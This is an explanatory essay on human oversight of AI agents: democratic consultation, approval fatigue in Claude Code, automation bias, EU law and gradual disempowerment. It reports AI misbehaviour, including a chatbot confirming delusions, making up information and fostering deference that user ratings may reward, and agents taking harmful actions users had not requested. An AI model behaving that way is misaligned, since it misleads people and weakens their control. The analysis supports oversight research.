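Even a fair consultation may change nothing if its organiser can ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels framework to measure how much power an organisation has handed over. Suppose a property company owns Ana's building and has the final say about the lift.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | The company asks the tenants, then decides |
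| 2 | The tenants write a decision, which the company carries out unless it vetoes or changes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | The company must carry out any feasible decision the tenants make |
| 4 | Certain events, such as any expense above €20,000, automatically trigger a binding decision by the tenants |
| 5 | The tenants also control when and how such decisions take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's community forums at level 1. OpenAI's consultation belongs there too, because OpenAI chose which proposals to adopt through an internal review. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by committing in advance to rules for accepting or rejecting the public's principles.

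A higher level isn't always better. A binding vote by tenants who haven't seen the inspection report could leave them with an unsafe lift, so the framework also covers whether participants are informed, representative and able to resist manipulation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) suggests that residents should set the goals and acceptable risks for AI in public spaces, and that experts should work out the technical details within those limits.

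Giving a citizens' panel the power to refuse an AI system's proposals may be a practical middle course. For example, the system could propose a budget based on everyone's answers, and a randomly chosen panel could block it and require a new one. The members would need enough time and information to recognise a bad budget, but not the skill to write one. Last year's budget should continue until the panel approves a new one, because the panel would have little real choice if blocking a budget meant that nobody paid for heating.

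### Cost, speed and capture

Altman's interviews, at two hours each for eight billion people, would take 16 billion hours, or about a year of full-time work for eight million people. An assembly of 150 people that met for five eight-hour days would take 6,000 hours. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that they should scale the effort to the risk and compare its cost with that of a harmful system. By that standard, it would be worth asking tenants to spend an evening discussing a €60,000 lift, but not a new light bulb.

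Some people worry that public participation would slow AI development and help less democratic countries get ahead. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes needn't be slow if organisations invest in better ones. That may be optimistic, since their own examples of binding decisions are mostly hypothetical. But speed matters less for general rules than for individual decisions. A six-month consultation is too slow for deciding where tonight's surplus food should go, but suitable for deciding how a charity should weigh distance against need for the next three years.

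Capture is harder to deal with, because each safeguard creates a new target. Lobbyists can't easily influence a randomly chosen assembly before the draw, but afterwards they have only 150 people to persuade. Whoever selects the experts or writes the agenda can influence the assembly without speaking to any of its members. Landemore's plan is especially vulnerable because its first stage would rely on AI companies to ask the public how to govern AI, and on the companies' own models to summarise the replies. For this reason, Landemore would have the United Nations convene the final assembly.

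An independent organiser can reduce the risk by drawing the members, inviting experts who disagree and publishing every contact with lobbyists. Funding matters as much as procedure, because a panel that depends on a company for its budget and information will struggle to refuse what the company wants. The money for the panel's full term should therefore be in place before it makes its first decision.

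## Human approval and decisions reserved for people

Most proposals for governing AI agents rely on human approval at some point, but people can approve something without thinking carefully about it. A citizens' panel that can block a budget protects the tenants only if its members think before they approve one. Likewise, asking Ana to approve a transfer protects her only if she thinks before she lets her assistant make it.

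An approval carries judgement if the person:

- knew the main alternatives, including doing nothing
- had enough time to compare them
- could refuse at a cost she could bear
- could state a reason for her choice.

The person deciding doesn't have to write down her reason, but if she couldn't give one when asked, she probably reacted to what was on the screen instead of making a choice.

This test requires more than consent. Ana can tap to authorise a transfer without weighing it, and the fund company may be able to hold her to it. But nobody should cite an approval that fails the test as evidence that a person thought the decision over. The test applies only to approvals that let the system act, so a refusal should stand even if she is in a hurry and can't explain it.

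### A tap and a vote

Suppose Ana's assistant finds a suitcase for €180. Her phone shows the item, the price and the card to be charged, and she approves the purchase with her fingerprint. She can refuse without penalty, and a few seconds is enough time to decide. She has a reason to approve, since she needs a suitcase and this one is within her budget. She doesn't know which other suitcases the assistant considered, but that hardly matters because she can return this one. The assistant could fix this by also showing her two runners-up.

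A tap was enough to approve the suitcase, but it would not be enough if the same screen read "Move €30,000 to Fund B". Ana doesn't know that Fund B would lock up her money for three years, or how it compares with leaving the money alone. If asked for her reason, she could say only that the assistant had suggested it.

The request about her share vote is little better. On the last morning for voting, the assistant writes, "Vote for the climate proposal? It matches your values." She can easily refuse, because she loses almost nothing by not voting. But the message omits the board's objections and the option to abstain, and she reads it on her way to work. She could say that she cares about the climate, but not whether this proposal would help.

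The assistant could send the question five days earlier, with the best argument from each side and no option preselected. Reading it might take three minutes, but reading one for every proposal at every company in a large fund could take her hundreds of hours. She would exercise more judgement by carefully choosing one voting policy, then reviewing the few proposals it doesn't settle.

### How people respond to approval requests

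Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, used to ask users by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because nearly all the commands may have been safe.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

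Based on these figures, approval seems to be very weak evidence that a command is safe. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 112 approved commands will still be dangerous. This estimate is rough because the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than ordinary users do.

Anthropic compared people with its automated check, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for most subscribers. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose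 their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An automated check works well for obviously dangerous commands, such as deleting a company's database. It would help Ana less, because an unsuitable fund looks much like a suitable one. Auto mode also compares actions with what the user asked for, but Ana asked only for "safe growth", which gives it little to compare against.

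Claude Code's users did pay attention to some requests for approval. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan explains what the agent intends to do before it starts, when it is still easy to change. Some of the rejections were probably just requests for revisions, but the difference is a good reason to ask people less often, and about whole plans, instead of constantly asking about single steps.

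Many people turn off some or all approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used the setting that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop reading them.

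People who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still oversee it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. The research summary site jc-aiwiki reports that automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

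Programmers can interrupt an agent effectively because they can watch the code appear. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that agents often act too fast for human overseers to intercept them. Ana couldn't interrupt an instant payment, so any check has to happen before the payment is sent.

Psychologists studied automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines, long before AI agents existed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students using only the instruments in a simulated cockpit noticed 97% of certain events. Students who also had a usually reliable computer aid noticed 59% of the same events when the aid failed to report them.

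Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to below 50%.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

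People can also give up a decision without an approval screen, by asking a chatbot what to do and then doing it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that she believes false things about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

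Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Two other severe kinds, in which people systematically handed over their moral judgements or handed over many of their decisions and actions, each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

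In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its answers word for word. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges and included advice on how many hours to wait before replying. In 0.018% of all conversations, people showed signs of having already acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 18,000. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

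People also seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on such ratings may reward it for taking over people's judgement. Such conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

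Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors. Their study covers one company's chatbot and uses another of that company's models as the judge. It mostly concerns advice, which a person still has to carry out. Someone who copies a message into her phone has a last chance to notice that it doesn't sound like her, and she loses that chance if an agent sends it.

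### What European law requires

Two European provisions require human involvement in automated decisions, and neither suits Ana's assistant well.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

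These requirements overlap with the test of a meaningful approval, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require that overseers have enough time or see the alternatives. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Awareness of the bias is unlikely to help much on its own if someone has to review hundreds of cases an hour.

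Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14. But the Commission can now limit how it applies to some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

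Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to an assistant that Ana chose to manage her savings, because managing a person's own money isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An assistant that assessed people's creditworthiness would generally be on the list, and its provider would have to build in human oversight. Ana would still have no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

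Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

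Using an agent doesn't always involve a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an agent that selects events for employees based on their declared interests. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* explains that Article 22 depends on the decision's effects and on whether human intervention is meaningful. A lender therefore shouldn't be able to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

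Article 22 works well when a bank's computer refuses Ana a loan, but it is less useful when her own assistant moves €30,000. The provider will argue that Ana made the decision herself, using a tool. If that argument fails, the provider may be able to rely on her contract or her explicit consent. She could then ask for human intervention, but it would come from the provider's staff, who know less about what she wants than she does. Article 22 might do more for other people the assistant makes decisions about, such as applicants it rejected if Ana rented out a flat.

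Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed replacing the article's prohibition with a weaker rule, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped that change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

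### Sorting decisions

Since neither provision specifies which decisions Ana should make herself, her provider needs another way to identify them. Four features of a decision matter most: how much she could lose, whether she can undo it, whether it is new to her, and how it affects other people. The assistant could go through the following questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Does the decision concern her body, her liberty, her legal status or a vote in a public election? If so, it is reserved, which means that she must make it herself, whatever the system has learned about her wishes.
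2. Could it seriously affect other people? If so, she approves it and gives a reason.
3. Could it cause her a large loss that she can't easily undo? If so, she approves it, waits, and confirms it.
4. Is it new to her and outside any mandate she has signed, or could it cost her more than a small sum? If so, she approves it.
5. If every answer is no, the assistant acts and reports what it did.

Adding up points for each feature would be simpler, but an irreversible and ruinous decision could then score too low to be reviewed because it was familiar and had little effect on others.

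| Decision | Main consideration | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Book a restaurant table that she can cancel for free | Small, reversible and familiar | Act and report |
| Book a table with a $200 cancellation fee | She could lose more than a small sum | Approve |
| Move €30,000 of savings into a fund with a three-year lock-up | She could lose a lot and can't get the money out | Approve after a delay |
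| Reply to her sister's email about her divorce | She can't unsend it, and it could damage the relationship | Approve after a delay |
| Vote her shares on a climate proposal | It affects the company's workers and other investors | Give a reason |
| Refuse life-prolonging treatment | It concerns her body, and she may die | Reserve |

Under the scheme, if Ana's mandate allows the assistant to move €1,500 of savings between two listed funds, it can do so and report the transfer. A transfer of €30,000 is subject to a delay. The assistant has to add related transfers together so that it can't avoid this delay by making 15 transfers of €2,000.

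A delay helps only if the system does nothing when Ana stays silent. She might have three days to reconsider the lock-up and one night to reconsider the email, which also gives her time to ask someone else.

Her share vote is harder to classify, because one small investor almost never changes the result. But if a million people use the same assistant, its interpretation of "cares about the climate" could decide the vote. Any assessment of the effect on others therefore has to include what the system does for all its users.

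Some programmers already choose when to approve an AI's actions themselves based on how the work affects others. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code write all his code in auto mode, but approves its actions himself when it reviews other teams' work. Claude Code also comes close to reserving one decision for people, because auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

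Refusing medical treatment needs the most care. Suppose the assistant has learned from years of messages that Ana hates hospitals and would probably refuse a feeding tube. Even if it is 99% sure, it shouldn't send the hospital a refusal, because that decision is reserved for Ana. The rule for when to ask depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong, but reserved decisions stay with her regardless of those odds. The doctor should ask her or, if she can no longer answer, look for an advance directive before considering the assistant's prediction.

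Ana should be free to choose a stricter safeguard for anything and to decide what amounts count as a small sum and a large loss, since a $200 fee may be trivial to one person and a week's food to another. A regulator could limit how far a provider may encourage her to raise those amounts.

### Loosening review in stages

A new assistant could start with strict safeguards that are loosened if it performs well. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from any mistake.

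If the AI made no mistakes with the first 100 patients, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Either rate might be acceptable for acne cream, but not for moving someone's life savings. The number of cases at each stage should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be. Review should also tighten again after a serious error or a major change to the model.

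The first stage works only if the doctor is really checking. An auditor could test this by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong prescription that nobody will fill, much as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands. Consumer assistants could run similar tests. If only 14% of savers notice that a test transfer would go to the wrong fund, the provider shouldn't be able to cite savers' approvals in a dispute. The provider should tell users about the tests in advance, and run few enough that people don't start mistaking real warnings for tests.

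### Objections to requiring human judgement

An adult can reasonably object that the scheme is paternalistic. If Ana wants an assistant to run her finances without bothering her, arguably she should be able to have one. The scheme is somewhat paternalistic, because it doesn't let her waive every delay or hand over a reserved decision. But it lets her delegate most decisions and overrules none of her choices, since she can still lock up her money after three days.

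The case for reserving a decision for the person herself is stronger when a mistake is permanent or when other people need to know that the decision was hers. The law already reserves some decisions for this reason. In England, someone else can sign a person's will only in her presence and at her direction. The list of reserved decisions should be short, because each addition takes away a choice that some people would sensibly make.

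The rule about wills also helps answer a second objection, that requiring approvals is hard on disabled people and those with little time. The rule reserves the decision for the person making the will without requiring her to hold a pen. Likewise, Ana could approve a transfer by voice, with an interpreter, or after talking it through with someone she trusts. A person who tires easily could choose the time of day when the assistant asks.

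The scheme should also reduce the number of requests. Suppose an assistant takes 60 actions a week. Approving all of them at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, and the user would probably give the later ones little thought. If 55 need no approval, four take 30 seconds each and one takes five minutes, the total is seven minutes. Even that may be a lot for someone who types with eye movements, so providers should measure how long approvals take for disabled users.

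Requiring reasons could easily become a formality, with people typing "fine" or asking the assistant to write something suitable. Even a good reason doesn't prove that someone thought before approving, because people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. Still, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a judge's reasons guide people who decide later cases, and Ana's could guide her assistant in the same way. Her reason might also reveal a mistake. If she approves a three-year lock-up "because I need the money in spring", the assistant should stop. The assistant mustn't draft the reason, and if most people type "fine", the provider should conclude that the safeguard has failed.

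Competition is a more serious problem, because providers may win customers by asking fewer questions. Anthropic says that programmers in organisations that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes when they used it, although the most productive programmers may have been the keenest to try it. Much of the time saved probably comes from routine steps, which the scheme also leaves to the agent. A legal minimum for irreversible decisions would stop providers from competing by dropping the remaining checks. It would work less well between countries, or in fast markets where traders lose to faster rivals if they wait for a person.

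### When many sensible delegations add up

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on Sharma and colleagues' study, argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could lead people to delegate so much to AI that they lose control of society, even if no AI seizes it. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. As AI becomes better and cheaper at people's jobs, each organisation has a good reason to replace them with it. Institutions then need people less, so people have less power to make institutions serve them. Losing power in one area also makes losses in others harder to resist. For example, people with less economic power may have less influence over the laws that could restore it.

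Shareholder voting shows how this might happen on a small scale. Ana lets her assistant vote on routine matters, which saves her time and has almost no downside for her. Millions of others do the same, fund managers rely on similar models, and companies write their proposals for AI readers. After ten years, investors still have the legal right to take back their votes, but few can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The sorting scheme wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to one decision at a time, and each of these decisions was reasonable.

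Loyal and competent assistants would make gradual disempowerment much less likely. Ana's assistant, for example, could warn her that investors were losing influence and help her get it back. But disloyal assistants and unequal access to good ones aren't the only dangers. Even if every investor had a loyal assistant, each assistant might truthfully tell her that studying proposals isn't worth her time. And people who can no longer judge proposals will find it hard to tell whether their assistants are loyal.

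Sceptics can also point out that people have delegated to experts and machines for centuries and are mostly better off. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who navigates by GPS instead of the stars has lost a skill but not necessarily any power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI being different from earlier technology because it could replace people in nearly every role at once. When a society relies on human experts, some people must still understand the work, and they can refuse to do it.

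The evidence doesn't settle whether institutions are becoming less responsive to people. Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations, which can't answer that question. The process is plausible, but nobody has good estimates of how far or how fast it might go. Some precautions are easy enough to be worth taking anyway.

The most useful safeguard would be for people to practise taking decisions back from the AI. A tenants' association that normally uses an AI to draft its budget could draft it without the AI every third year. A fund could ask a few dozen randomly chosen investors to study ten proposals a year and vote without AI recommendations. If they couldn't do it, or needed months to learn how, the fund would find out while it still employed people who could teach them. Only people should decide whether to renew the system's authority, and the practice would give them some idea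 of what they could manage without it.
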